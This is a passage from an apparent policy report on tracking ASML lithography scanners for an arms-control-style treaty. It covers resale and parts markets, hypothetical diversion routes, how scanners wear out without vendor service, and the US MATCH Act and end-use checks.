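An owner could also explain an empty bay by reporting that the scanner had been scrapped. This would stand out because owners scrap so few. More than 5,000 of ASML's lithography systems were still active at the end of 2022, according to *Revitalization through refurbishment* (Powers, 2023). If those were 95 percent of the systems ASML had sold over 30 years, owners had retired around 260, or about nine a year worldwide. At the same rate, owners in China would retire about one of their 340 or so immersion scanners every two years, so three in one year would deserve an explanation.

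The retirement rate will rise as the machines age. But inspectors could attend every retirement even if there were several times as many, and owners would have little reason to object to waiting for an inspector.

### Moves between halls of one site

A fab could also move a scanner to another building on the same site, perhaps one that inspectors never enter. Semiconductor Digest's *Air Caster Technology in the Cleanroom Environment* (2021) describes using air casters, pads that float a load on a thin film of compressed air, to move lithography equipment weighing 20,000 pounds (about nine tonnes). With no trucks or customs papers needed and less to dismantle, an immersion scanner might be printing again in three to five weeks. Its data would then resume from the same site, so the gap could look like a long repair.

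Inspectors could make a secret move harder by checking where a scanner could go as well as where it is. A scanner needs a pedestal isolated from vibration, a floor strong enough to carry it, and a route wide enough to bring it in. The fab could declare every suitable pedestal on its floor plans, and any that were finished but empty would be worth revisiting. Inspectors could also put a camera or laser curtain at each hall's equipment door.

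Showing inspectors the same scanner twice would be easier between halls than between fabs, because a fab could move the scanner to another hall overnight. But the fab could not realign it by morning, so a test wafer in each hall would reveal the deception.

EUV scanners would be much harder to move around a site. The second hall would need its own overhead crane and extra ceiling height, with space below for the laser and vacuum pumps. Inspectors could use the building's plans to identify the few suitable halls before anyone installed a machine.

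## Used scanners, refurbishers and spare parts

Most scanners that move from one fab to another are sold openly. But a machine can disappear from the record after a sale, because the seller has little reason to track it once paid and the new owner may never contact its maker.

### Who buys and sells used machines

Most used machines come from fabs that have replaced them or closed a production line. According to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*, its systems often outlast the first customer's need for them, and many customers then sell them. Some go straight to another fab, while others go back to ASML, which reconditions them in the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States and resells them.

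The rest are sold through intermediaries. TrendForce reports that South Korean memory makers have traditionally sold their old equipment through brokers. Leasing companies sell machines when a lease ends, and banks sell them when a borrower defaults. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) cites sources who say that international banks regularly auction older chipmaking equipment. Auctions in China sold older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025, according to Alibaba Auction listings that Reuters reviewed. Independent dealers buy machines that nobody wants whole and sell the parts.

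Nobody publishes a total for this market, but ASML reports its own sales of used systems. ASML (2026) gives the figures for 2024 and 2025, and the company's later results show 12 sold in the first quarter of 2026 and five in the second.

| Period | New lithography systems sold | Used systems sold | Used share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 380 | 38 | 9% |
| 2025 | 300 | 27 | 8% |
| First half of 2026 | 153 | 17 | 10% |

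The drop from 12 to five is probably not a trend, since the quarterly figure also moved between four and nine during 2025. ASML's used sales are small compared with its installed base of more than 5,000 systems. If each system were resold once every 15 years, there would be over 330 resales a year, and ASML would handle about a tenth of them. The 15-year interval is a guess, but even if it were 50 years, most resales would not go through ASML.

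### Old dry machines and used immersion scanners

Most of the machines ASML refurbishes are of little use for making AI chips. According to Powers in 2023, ASML refurbished around 30 machines in a typical year, 20 to 25 of them from the old PAS family. About 1,800 machines of one PAS series, the PAS 5500, were still in use then, or 95 percent of those ASML had made. They remain in use because many products don't need fine features. Some chips also need smaller or thinner wafers, or wafers that aren't silicon, which newer scanners may not accept.

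A treaty body could leave PAS 5500 machines out of its registry and lose very little. The best models use 193 nm light with an NA of 0.75, so by the Rayleigh criterion they cannot print anything smaller than about 64 nm, compared with 36 nm for an immersion scanner. They also take wafers of at most 200 mm, which have less than half the area of the 300 mm wafers that advanced fabs use.

That leaves five to ten refurbished machines a year from other families, and some of those were dry scanners too. ASML itself therefore probably sold no more than ten used immersion scanners a year. Direct sales and auctions would add to this, but owners have little reason to sell good immersion scanners while ASML is struggling to make enough new ones. Even if owners sold 3 percent of the world's 1,300 to 1,800 EUV and immersion scanners each year, that would be only 39 to 54 sales, or about one a week, which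 is few enough for a small office to check every machine before it was shipped.

EUV scanners have barely reached the used market. ASML had not refurbished any by late 2023, although it designed them to be refurbished. The oldest ones will eventually become too slow for their first owners, and a treaty should have its resale rules ready before then.

### One scanner through two resales

Suppose a memory maker in South Korea bought an NXT:1980i in 2017, no longer needs it in 2027, and sells it through a broker to a contract chipmaker in Malaysia. If ASML moves and reinstalls the scanner, its records will show the new address. If the buyer uses independent movers and its own technicians, ASML may still list the scanner in South Korea. The broker knows both parties but has a commercial reason to keep their names private.

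Five years later the Malaysian firm goes bankrupt, and its bank auctions the equipment. The winning bidder is a trading company in Singapore, registered a month earlier, whose real owner is a Chinese fab. The bank checks that the bidder can pay. Its staff probably don't know what an immersion scanner can print, and may describe it in the sale documents as "used semiconductor equipment".

The trading company then ships the crates to a free port in another country, where goods can be stored without formally entering that country. New papers list a different seller and buyer and a lower value. Customs officers at the final destination see a shipment from a country that has never had an advanced fab, and nothing in the papers links it to the scanner that ASML delivered in 2017.

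The company could also take the machine apart. It might sell the laser to one buyer, the lens to another and the two wafer stages to a third, then send the frame, with its nameplate, to a scrapyard. The scanner would be recorded as scrapped, but most of its valuable parts would still be in use.

A registry that required both sides to report each sale would catch some of this, because the bank would have to name a buyer and the buyer would have to give an address. The fraud would be much harder if every buyer also needed either a declared fab to put the scanner in or a dealer's licence. Licensed dealers would keep their stock in declared warehouses, where inspectors could count it. The trading company in this example has neither a fab nor a warehouse, so the bank would have to reject its bid.

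### Which export rules apply

Export controls generally depend on what a machine can do, and a used scanner needs the same licence as a new one of the same type. The Dutch foreign ministry, in a statement that Shah and colleagues quote, says its controls rest on the EU's regulation for dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) and on additional national measures. The ministry requires a licence for all equipment, components and technology that "explicitly fall under these rules". Exporters can usually ship a part without a licence if the control lists do not describe it.

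Since September 2024, the Dutch national measures have covered immersion scanners with an overlay of 2.4 nm or better, including the NXT:1980i. The XT:1900i, from 2007, has optics with the same NA, but its overlay of 4.6 nm falls outside the limit. It would be poorly suited to multi-patterning, but a state short of scanners might still want it for less demanding layers.

Dutch licences apply to goods leaving the Netherlands, so when a Korean owner resells a scanner that ASML delivered years ago, the Dutch government has no say unless it attached conditions to the original licence. Most immersion scanners left before they needed a licence. American rules reach further because they can apply to foreign machines that contain US technology and to transfers within a country. They also depend on what the buyer makes. According to TrendForce's summary, they bar exports to China of equipment for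 making logic chips at 14 nm or below, DRAM (working memory) at 18 nm or below, or flash memory with 128 or more layers.

A rule based on which chips the buyer makes is hard to enforce for used equipment. A fab that makes 28 nm chips could lawfully buy a scanner and resell it two years later to a fab that makes 7 nm chips. The second sale might be illegal under US law, but if both fabs are in China, the scanner won't go through customs.

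### The Korean warehouses

Fear of breaking these rules can stop legal sales. In March 2024 the Financial Times reported, citing three traders of used equipment, that Samsung and SK Hynix had been storing old machines in warehouses since 2022. Accounts of that story differ. Mobile World Live and Reuters' *Samsung, SK hynix now store rather than sell used chipmaking equipment* describe a general halt to sales of used equipment, while Korea Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix stop selling used chipmaking equipment to China* describes a halt to sales to Chinese buyers. Samsung said only that it followed US export rules, and SK Hynix declined to comment.

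All these accounts come from the same few traders, so they don't confirm one another. But the Korean firms had plausible motives for holding equipment back. One of the newspaper's sources said some Chinese buyers were reselling equipment to Russia, which could have drawn the firms into a sanctions case over machines they no longer owned. TrendForce reports a rumour that the firms held back even unrestricted tools to win "validated end user" status, which let approved companies bring American equipment into their Chinese fabs without a licence for each shipment. Washington withdrew that status at the end of 2025 and moved both firms to annual approvals, so they still have a reason to be careful.

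Storage costs were modest by the industry's standards. In *South Korean manufacturers rumored to consider 'full liquidation' of old equipment*, Fan and Wu put the rent at more than 20 billion won (about $14.6 million) a year, roughly a fifth of the price of one new immersion scanner.

The reluctance seems to have eased since. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Selling 100+ Tools from Xi’an and Korea* (2026) describes a public tender for about 123 idle machines, 86 of them at Samsung's flash memory fab in Xi'an, China. The report doesn't say whether any are scanners. If some of those in Xi'an are, a Chinese buyer could collect them by truck without creating an import record. A treaty body would need sellers to report such tenders, because it could not rely on customs data.

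### Parts for old scanners

The trade in parts is harder to follow than the trade in whole machines, but evidence from China suggests that it already matters. The Financial Times reported that fabs there had upgraded their immersion scanners. Tom's Hardware, summarising that report, adds that some of the parts came from machines that dealers had dismantled abroad and others from suppliers working in legal grey areas. Current rules allow ASML to do basic maintenance on these scanners but not to improve them beyond narrow limits, so the fabs turned to others for the upgrades.

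If better stages let a fab expose 10 percent more wafers on each of 30 scanners, it gains the output of three more scanners, though inspectors would still count 30.

Tom's Hardware points out that regulators struggle to tell a like-for-like repair from an upgrade, particularly when someone other than the maker does the work. Inspectors could distinguish the two by recording each scanner's overlay and speed during the opening inventory and measuring them again after a major repair. If a machine's output has risen from 250 wafers an hour to 275, it has been upgraded, even if the invoice lists only a repair.

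ASML runs a large parts trade of its own. It buys back outdated machines partly to reuse their modules. ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation* gives a 2025 reuse rate of 90 percent for parts returned by customers and its own factories. These parts should be fairly easy to trace, since one company handles them throughout. The rate excludes parts that were never returned, which are the ones an inspector would worry about.

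The scanners already in China may be Chinese engineers' largest stock of parts. @lithos_graphein warns that if the MATCH Act forced ASML to abandon them, Chinese toolmakers would be free to take them apart and copy them piece by piece.

### Used parts in the Chinese EUV prototype

The most serious claim about used parts is that they went into China's prototype EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025, citing two people with knowledge of the project, that the machine's builders were salvaging components from older ASML machines and buying parts from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets. It said intermediary companies sometimes hid the final buyer. One of those people and another source said the prototype also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was not aware of such reports, Nikon declined to comment, and the Chinese authorities did not respond.

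The report does not say that anyone dismantled an EUV scanner. "Older ASML machines" could easily mean DUV scanners, which are common in China and contain stages, sensors and control systems that an EUV team could study or adapt. That would also fit ASML's statement that it has never sold an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. But Reuters describes a team of about 100 recent graduates who reverse-engineer components from both EUV and DUV machines. Each works at a desk with its own camera, and those who can put a part back together receive bonuses. If that is right, the project has at least some genuine EUV parts. ASML's suppliers seem a more likely source than ASML, whose denial in June 2026 covered only its own shipments.

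All the information about the parts, except the auction listings, depends on anonymous sources. But the sources had detailed knowledge, and their account of how buyers use intermediaries to conceal their involvement matches what is known about the DUV parts trade.

By December 2025 the prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for that was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Reuters' sources blamed the delay largely on the optics, because the team had struggled to get mirrors comparable to those Zeiss makes for ASML. Zeiss makes these mirrors only for ASML, so a set could leak from few places. More ordinary components have many makers and owners, and the team evidently found them. This supports keeping the registry's list of tracked modules short.

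### Borrowing from aviation

Like scanners, aircraft last for decades, change owners several times and end up as spare parts, but the aviation industry keeps better records of them than the chip industry keeps of scanners.

Title to scanners could be registered the way title to aircraft is. Since 2006 an international registry, run from Ireland under the Cape Town Convention, has recorded sales of aircraft and engines and loans secured on them. Each entry uses the maker's serial number, and anyone can search it. A registered claim generally beats an unregistered one, so a buyer who doesn't register risks losing the aircraft to someone who has registered a claim. Banks and leasing companies would insist on registering scanners to protect their money, and inspectors would get an ownership record without having to compile it themselves. However, a state that wanted to hide a scanner would not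 care whether its title was secure. Shell companies could also register as easily as real ones, so the registry would have to ask who ultimately owned each buyer.

The treaty could also give ASML a right of first refusal, so that owners would have to let it match any offer for a used scanner. ASML would then learn in advance of every sale that followed the rules, and could buy the scanner itself if the sale looked doubtful. Buying 40 used immersion scanners a year at half the price of new ones would cost about €1.3 billion, or 3 percent of the sales ASML expects in 2026, and ASML would recover much of this by reselling them. Its refurbishing centres would need to more than double their output. Fabs could fairly object that ASML might use the right to keep cheap used machines from customers so that they buy new ones. Letting the treaty body decide which sales ASML could block would remove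 most of the temptation to do so.

The best precedent for scrapping scanners is the F-14 fighter. When the US Navy retired it in 2006, Iran was the only other country that flew it, and Iran badly needed spares. The Pentagon stopped selling F-14 parts in early 2007 and hired a contractor to shred retired jets. Shredding every old scanner would waste the many parts that ASML can reuse, so the treaty should let owners return critical modules to the maker instead of destroying them in front of inspectors.

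Numbered modules would need documents that stay with them. In aviation, an approved company issues a release certificate for each part it makes or repairs. Parts whose failure could destroy an aircraft, such as turbine discs, also need records going back to the factory. A disc without those records is nearly worthless because no airline may legally fly with it.

Forged certificates can still get through such a system. AOG Technics, a small London broker, sold thousands of engine parts with false certificates until 2023, and airlines found its parts in more than 100 engines. The maintenance arm of the Portuguese airline TAP uncovered the fraud when it asked the engine maker Safran about a suspicious document, which Safran confirmed was forged. Paper certificates are too easy to fake, so certificates for scanner modules should be entries in the maker's database that buyers can look up.

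TAP had a strong reason to ask, because a bad part could have brought down an aircraft. A fab that buys a smuggled wafer stage cares only whether it works, and would accept it without papers. Certificates would help honest buyers avoid stolen parts and would make smuggled ones harder to sell outside China. An inspector would still have to open a scanner and read the numbers on its parts to find smuggled ones already installed.

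## How long scanners run once vendor support ends

The MATCH Act could force ASML to withdraw its engineers and spare parts from Chinese fabs in 2027. The fabs already buy some scanner parts from dealers and would then need far more. Estimates of how long the scanners would last range from under a year to decades, partly because people mean different things by "last". A scanner can stop working altogether. It can lose precision, so that a fab can still use it to make 28 nm chips but not the finest layers of a 7 nm chip. Or it can stay precise but print more slowly, because its light is dimmer or repairs take longer.

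### What wears out in a DUV scanner

The laser chamber has the shortest known life of any part. The laser makes each pulse with an electrical discharge between two electrodes, and the discharges slowly erode them. A busy fab has to replace the chamber every 15 to 17 months. A fab can probably run a chamber past its rated life, but the pulse energy becomes less steady and eventually the laser stops working.

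Cymer and Gigaphoton make these lasers, and ChinaTalk suggests that a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, could replace them if both withdrew. Its lasers would have to produce light in an extremely narrow band of wavelengths, because the lens focuses each wavelength at a slightly different distance. A laser with a wider band would keep the scanner running but blur its finest patterns.

The projection lens should last about as long as the scanner. Years of 193 nm light slowly change the glass, and vapours in the air can leave a film on it, so the lens lets through less light and distorts the image slightly. The scanner can correct some of the distortion by moving lens elements. If a lens failed, the fab would probably have to take one from another scanner, because Zeiss makes the lenses for ASML and no other company is known to make compatible ones.

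Immersion scanners also have a hood that holds the water in place while the wafer moves underneath. Dirt on the hood can shed particles into the water, and a worn hood can let in bubbles, which spoil the pattern. The wafer table is covered in thousands of tiny pins. If some wear down, the wafer no longer lies flat and parts of it go out of focus. Independent suppliers already sell tables for older dry scanners, and a good machine shop might be able to make some of the hood's simpler parts.

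The stages in ASML's NXT scanners float on magnetic fields, so their motors have no rubbing surfaces to wear out, but their hoses and cables bend with every movement. A scanner that makes 1.45 million passes a year, with 96 fields in each, moves between fields about 139 million times. Chinese fabs have reportedly found replacement stages and sensors through dealers, so these parts are less of an obstacle than the lens.

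### What wears out in an EUV scanner

China has no EUV scanners, but a treaty would also have to cover the possibility of ASML withdrawing from a country that has them. EUV scanners would probably fail much sooner than DUV scanners, because they make their light by blasting tin close to a delicate mirror.

That mirror, the collector, gathers the light and sends it into the scanner. Hydrogen gas carries away most of the tin, but some settles on the mirror. Suppose a collector loses 0.05 percent of its original reflectivity with every billion pulses. At 50,000 pulses a second, 60 percent of the time, it would lose almost half its reflectivity in a year. The scanner would have to expose each field for longer, so it would print fewer wafers.

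The droplet generator pushes molten tin through a nozzle that a small impurity can block. Tin is easy to supply, because a generator firing continuously would use only about a quarter of a kilogram a day. Replacement generators are harder to supply, and the scanner produces no light without one. The Trumpf drive laser that vaporises the tin lasts longer, although its optics and amplifiers need regular replacement. Other companies make powerful carbon dioxide lasers, but fitting one to the scanner would take a major redesign.

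ASML does not publish service lives for most of these parts. Apart from the figure for the DUV laser chamber, the intervals in the table are rough estimates.

| Part | Life in heavy use | Main effect of wear | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV laser chamber | 15–17 months | The scanner stops | Gigaphoton or Cymer, whichever did not supply the laser; perhaps RSLaser |
| DUV projection lens | Life of the scanner | It loses precision and slows down | Another scanner |
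| Immersion hood | Several years, with regular cleaning | More defects | Another scanner; machine shops for simple parts |
| Wafer table | Several years | It loses precision | Independent suppliers for some models |
| Stage hoses, cables and sensors | Several years | It loses precision or stops | Dealers and Chinese manufacturers |
| EUV collector | About a year | It slows down | None outside ASML's supply chain |
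| EUV droplet generator | Weeks to months | It stops | None outside ASML's supply chain |
| EUV drive laser | Years, with shorter-lived components | It slows down, then stops | No ready replacement |

### Software and calibration

A maker can lock some functions and diagnostic tools behind software keys. If those keys expired, every scanner could stop on the same day, even those with new parts. ASML has not said publicly whether any of its keys expire. If they don't, a scanner could keep running its old software and would miss only later improvements.

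Keys can also control what a scanner can do. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a US rule of December 2024 restricts software that unlocks configurations useful in multi-patterning. The institute adds that Chinese engineers have reportedly kept building their own tools for making 7 nm chips on older ASML machines, so software locks may only slow a skilled fab down.

Calibration is probably a bigger problem than keys, because replacing one part can shift the alignment of everything around it. A fab measures overlay on its finished wafers and feeds corrections back to the scanner, so its own engineers can correct errors that stay the same from wafer to wafer. When errors change unpredictably, they have to find the faulty part instead, which is much harder without ASML's diagnostic software and experience.

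A loss of precision would affect advanced chips first. If a scanner's overlay error doubled from 2.4 nm to 4.8 nm, it would grow from an eighth of a gap to a quarter in the earlier multi-patterning example, where lines and gaps are about 19 nm wide. On a 28 nm chip, where the tightest gaps are about 45 nm wide, the doubled error would be only about a tenth of a gap.

### Three estimates of how long the fleet would last

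ChinaTalk reports the shortest estimate, from unnamed experts who think advanced lithography and etching machines in China would be inoperable within a year of losing service. They reason that the machines need constant maintenance and that fabs could not restart them after a breakdown.

The life of laser chambers gives one way to test the one-year estimate. Suppose Cymer and Gigaphoton stopped supplying chambers on the same day, no fab had spares, and the chambers in use had evenly spread ages. After a year, only 20 to 31 percent of scanners would have a chamber still within its rated life. The estimate is therefore plausible if those conditions hold, but one spare chamber per scanner would add 15 to 17 months. Chinese fabs have expected tighter controls for years and have had plenty of time to buy spares.

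ChinaTalk itself expects a slower decline, since the vendors' local engineers would stay and unauthorised companies already copy and sell parts. It thinks parts would be a bigger problem than labour, and says nobody really knows how fabs would replace them. It also thinks China's advanced chipmaking might stop for some years if the scanners failed, because domestic lithography is much further behind than domestic etching. ASML's chief executive also expects DUV scanners to keep running, although he has a commercial reason to say a servicing ban would not work.

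FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the MATCH Act, says that ending service and tightening exports could make Huawei's machines obsolete within a few years. This is consistent with a slow decline, since a scanner can become obsolete while it still works.

The longest estimate comes from ASML's old PAS 5500 machines, most of which still work after decades. Although these machines are simpler than immersion scanners and had vendor support for much of that time, they suggest that a fab willing to accept older kinds of chip could use an immersion scanner for a very long time. The American Enterprise Institute also says that China's fleet could run "indefinitely", but it assumes that servicing continues.

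| Estimate | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Inoperable within a year | Fabs have few spares, no other source of lasers and no engineers able to make difficult repairs |
| A decline over several years | Former vendor engineers stay, and dealers or Chinese companies supply most of the parts |
| Nearly indefinite use for older chips | Fabs accept less precision and more downtime, and can still get lasers |

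The middle estimate seems most likely for China's immersion scanners. Some would fail in the first year, and more would become unsuitable for 7 nm chips over the next two or three years. But fabs could move the unsuitable scanners to less demanding layers and save the best ones for the finest work.

### What happened when vendors withdrew before

The case of Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker, best supports the one-year estimate. In October 2018 the United States barred American companies from supplying it without a licence. US toolmakers pulled out their engineers, and the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC suspended its work on Jinhua's production process. Jinhua was still preparing for mass production and had to put its plans on hold.

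But Jinhua lost its process partner and several toolmakers before it had learned to run the fab. An established company like SMIC already has working recipes and experienced staff. Jinhua also recovered eventually. By late 2024, the trade press was reporting that it sold DDR4, an older type of memory chip, at low prices.

Established fabs coped better after October 2022, when new US rules stopped Americans from supporting advanced chipmaking in China. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which make etching, deposition and inspection machines, withdrew staff from leading Chinese fabs. SMIC still made the 7 nm processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, which went on sale in August 2023. But according to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron could go on servicing their machines in these fabs. The case therefore shows that Chinese engineers can manage without some vendors, but gives little evidence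 of whether they could manage without ASML.

Russia comes closer to a full withdrawal of lithography support. Western toolmakers stopped supplying its fabs after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, but the country's largest chipmaker, Mikron, has kept producing simple chips such as those in bank cards. The Dutch newspaper Trouw reported in 2024 that Russian companies were getting parts for old ASML machines through Chinese intermediaries. These were mostly dry machines from the PAS 5500 family, which have a large second-hand market. China would find immersion parts harder to buy, and because no friendly neighbour has hundreds of the same scanners, it would have to rely on its own machines for parts.

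### If fabs strip some scanners to repair others

A simple model shows how quickly that could shrink the fleet. If fabs begin with N₀ scanners and dismantle a fraction s of the remaining ones each year, the number left after t years is:

N = N₀ × (1 − s)^t

Starting with 343 immersion scanners and dismantling a fifth each year leaves 343 × 0.8³, or about 176, after three years.

| Share dismantled each year | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
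|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 309 | 250 | 203 |
| 20% | 274 | 176 | 112 |
| 30% | 240 | 118 | 58 |

If fabs dismantled 20 percent of their scanners in the first year, they would take apart 69 to maintain the other 274. Each dismantled scanner would have to supply four others with scarce parts for a year. That is reasonable for stages, lenses and electronics, which fail at different times.

Taking parts from dismantled scanners would not work for laser chambers, because those chambers would be partly worn too. If the average chamber had half its life left, the 343 chambers would provide roughly 2,600 to 3,000 months of use in total, enough to run the whole fleet for eight or nine months, or 100 scanners for about two and a half years. The model therefore assumes that fabs can get new chambers from somewhere.

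An estimated loss of a fifth of scanners a year may be too high if fabs can get parts without the vendor. Iran received 79 F-14 fighters before the United States ended its support in 1979, and it was probably still flying two or three dozen of them in the 2010s by stripping others for parts and smuggling in more. Even with losses in war, that is a decline of only about 3 percent a year. Scanners may decline faster, though, because fabs run them day and night, while fighters spend most of their time on the ground.

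The remaining scanners might also slow down. If each lost 10 percent of its speed every year, 176 of them would do the work of about 128 after three years. Chinese-built scanners could replace some of the lost output, but the 20 planned for 2027 are far fewer than the 69 that fabs would dismantle in a year.

Even a much smaller fleet would be a problem for a treaty. Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million logic dies would require between two and eleven immersion scanners, by the earlier estimates. If the fleet shrank by 20 percent a year, it would take more than 15 years to fall to eleven. Denying service would make chips scarcer and more expensive in China long before it made a secret programme impossible.

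### What the MATCH Act would do about servicing

Current rules allow ASML to service scanners in China that it could no longer sell there. The MATCH Act would give allied governments a deadline for adopting American limits on both sales and servicing. If they missed it, the United States would extend its own rules to their machines.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), introduced on 13 April, sets the deadline at 150 days after the bill becomes law and allows one extension of up to 90 days. It would require a licence to service machines at listed Chinese fabs and make it policy to refuse one. The U.S. Congress text of the original House bill includes a similar policy. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a replacement text that appeared a week after the Senate bill, gives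 allies 240 days and drops the policy of refusing servicing licences.

| Term | Senate bill | House replacement text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Servicing at listed fabs | Licence needed, with a policy of refusal | Licence needed, with no stated policy in the main clause |
| Fabs covered | Chinese-owned advanced fabs, and all sites of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei and Chinese toolmakers | Most advanced fabs in China, and sites of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and Chinese toolmakers |
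| Existing foreign-owned fabs in China | Exempt | Mostly exempt |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

The House and Senate bills as introduced were roughly the same in substance on servicing, but the House replacement differs. ChinaTalk's description of the two versions as identical in substance therefore does not fit the replacement.

The House wording is also unclear. Its main clause is stricter on exports than on servicing, which suggests its drafters meant to allow some repairs. But a later clause requires officials to certify every year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", apparently meaning the presumption of denial that applies to exports. A strict administration could use that clause to refuse almost all servicing applications.

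The House committee amended this text again before approving it 36 to 8 on 22 April, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* says a House revision softened the terms for machines already installed but kept the 150-day deadline. The replacement text gives 240 days instead, and it is unclear which deadline the committee approved.

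Both texts define servicing to include remote diagnosis, software updates, calibration, training and advice as well as in-person repairs, so ASML could not avoid a ban by helping over the phone. According to ChinaTalk, the language leaves it unclear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still deliver lasers. However, the Senate bill also covers exports to the listed fabs, including foreign products with any American content. Cymer is American, so its laser chambers would almost certainly fall under the ban. Gigaphoton's might too, depending on their American content and how strictly officials enforced the rule.

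The bill has since become part of the negotiations over the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news story on Senator Jim Banks' website, reported in July that the Senate's leading negotiators would include it in a package of amendments. The House passed its own defence bill that month by 216 to 212, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026). *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reported on 5 December that Congress was still trying to add the MATCH Act to the final version and hoped to vote before the holiday recess. The report gives the allies' deadline as 150 days. If the bill became law on 31 December with that deadline, allies would have until 30 May 2027, or late August with the full extension.

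### The Dutch and ASML positions

The Dutch government formally rejected the US MATCH Act in November, citing its sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government considers US reach over ASML's business in China unacceptable between partners. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in December, according to *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026).

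The Dutch objection is mainly about who decides. The Netherlands already restricts exports of immersion scanners and could limit servicing under its own law. According to 葉, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has similarly said that allies should negotiate export controls with one another.

ASML calls the bill a bad idea that would speed up China's development of its own equipment, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, close to everything ASML expects to earn in China this year. 葉 cites a JPMorgan estimate that the controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent. ASML could still be right about the effect on China, but with this much money at stake, its opposition is weak evidence.

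Dutch resistance could also make a withdrawal incomplete. ChinaTalk notes that in 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Washington dropped the sanctions within months. ASML would find it harder to defy Washington because it depends on Cymer's lasers and other American technology.

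### Denying service or keeping sight of the scanners

The American Enterprise Institute argues that new export controls will achieve little while ASML keeps the existing fleet running. It would base a servicing ban on a scanner's capability rather than its owner, so that even a fab missing from the government's list could not get a capable machine serviced. Chiu adds that continued servicing speeds up China's work on its own immersion scanners.

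@lithos_graphein, by contrast, argues that ASML's service contracts keep Chinese toolmakers away from several hundred of its machines, and that if ASML left, Shanghai Aishengna could service the scanners, copy their parts and study the data they produce. The engineer also thinks there is no hurry. In this account, Nikon makes immersion scanners as good as ASML's but cannot get them into advanced fabs, so a less experienced Chinese company would have even less chance while fabs could still buy from ASML.

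This argument is more convincing about data than about parts. Independent engineers in China have reportedly already replaced stages and optics, so Chinese companies don't have to wait for ASML to leave before they open its scanners. Copying parts may also not be enough, because the integration problem that Gilli and colleagues describe for EUV probably applies to immersion scanners too, though to a lesser extent. But a company that serviced hundreds of scanners would learn which parts fail, how errors build up and which repairs work, which is how ASML learned much of what it knows. There is no public evidence on how much of the data a Chinese toolmaker could read without ASML's software.

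The comparison with Nikon is weaker because the Chinese government can tell state-owned fabs to buy domestic scanners and can compensate them for the lost output, whereas fabs that choose machines on commercial grounds may well keep choosing ASML.

Inspectors would lose information if ASML left, whoever is right about China's toolmakers. If ASML visits each of the 343 scanners every two weeks, it makes about 8,900 visits a year. Most of these would stop, and the rest would be at exempt foreign-owned fabs and any Chinese fabs that the final law left out. The remote data would probably stop too, since remote diagnosis counts as servicing and a fab has no reason to send data to a company that can't help it. Orders for spare parts, which show roughly where scanners are running, would go to dealers instead.

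Stripping scanners for parts would make the loss worse. In the example above, fabs would have taken apart 167 scanners after three years, and the modules would be in other machines, in warehouses or on the second-hand market. A false report of scrapping would no longer stand out. To check one, inspectors would need to find the missing scanner's modules.

Withdrawing service would also be a slow way to punish a state that broke a treaty. One immersion scanner could print 100,000 AI chips in about seven weeks, long before most laser chambers wore out. And if ASML had already stopped servicing the state's scanners because of export controls, a treaty body could not threaten to withdraw that service.

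One compromise would be to license servicing on the condition that engineers file the visit records described earlier. The House text might allow this, because its main clause requires a licence but does not require refusal. The Senate's policy of refusal would leave almost no room for it. The Dutch government could attach the same condition under its own rules. But China would have to agree to the reports, or the engineers could face prosecution for making them.

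If no such deal was possible, ASML could at least record the same details on its last visit to each scanner. But with a fifth of the fleet dismantled for parts in the first year, at least 69 of the 343 entries would soon be wrong, as would the entry for every scanner that had received those parts.

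## End-use checks on chipmaking equipment in China

If the MATCH Act drove ASML's engineers out of China, US officials would still have a way into some Chinese fabs through end-use checks. On these visits, they confirm that controlled American goods are where the buyer said they would be and that the buyer is using them as declared. The checks probably seldom involve complete scanners, because no American company makes advanced ones. A Dutch company bought the last competitive American maker in 2001, according to the audit office of the US Congress (GAO 2008). But American etching and deposition machines are in the same buildings as the scanners, so the checks give some idea of how much access China allows.

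### How a US check works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, makes two kinds of check. It checks whether the buyer is genuine before shipment (a pre-license check) and looks for the goods afterwards (a post-shipment verification).

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) describes how an end-use check works. Specialists search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments. They notify the foreign government, the company or both, and an export control officer arranges the visit through the US embassy. The officer visits the goods' final destination, collects evidence and recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying, and "unfavorable" means there are signs of misuse or diversion.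 "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer would not cooperate or the officer could not find the goods.

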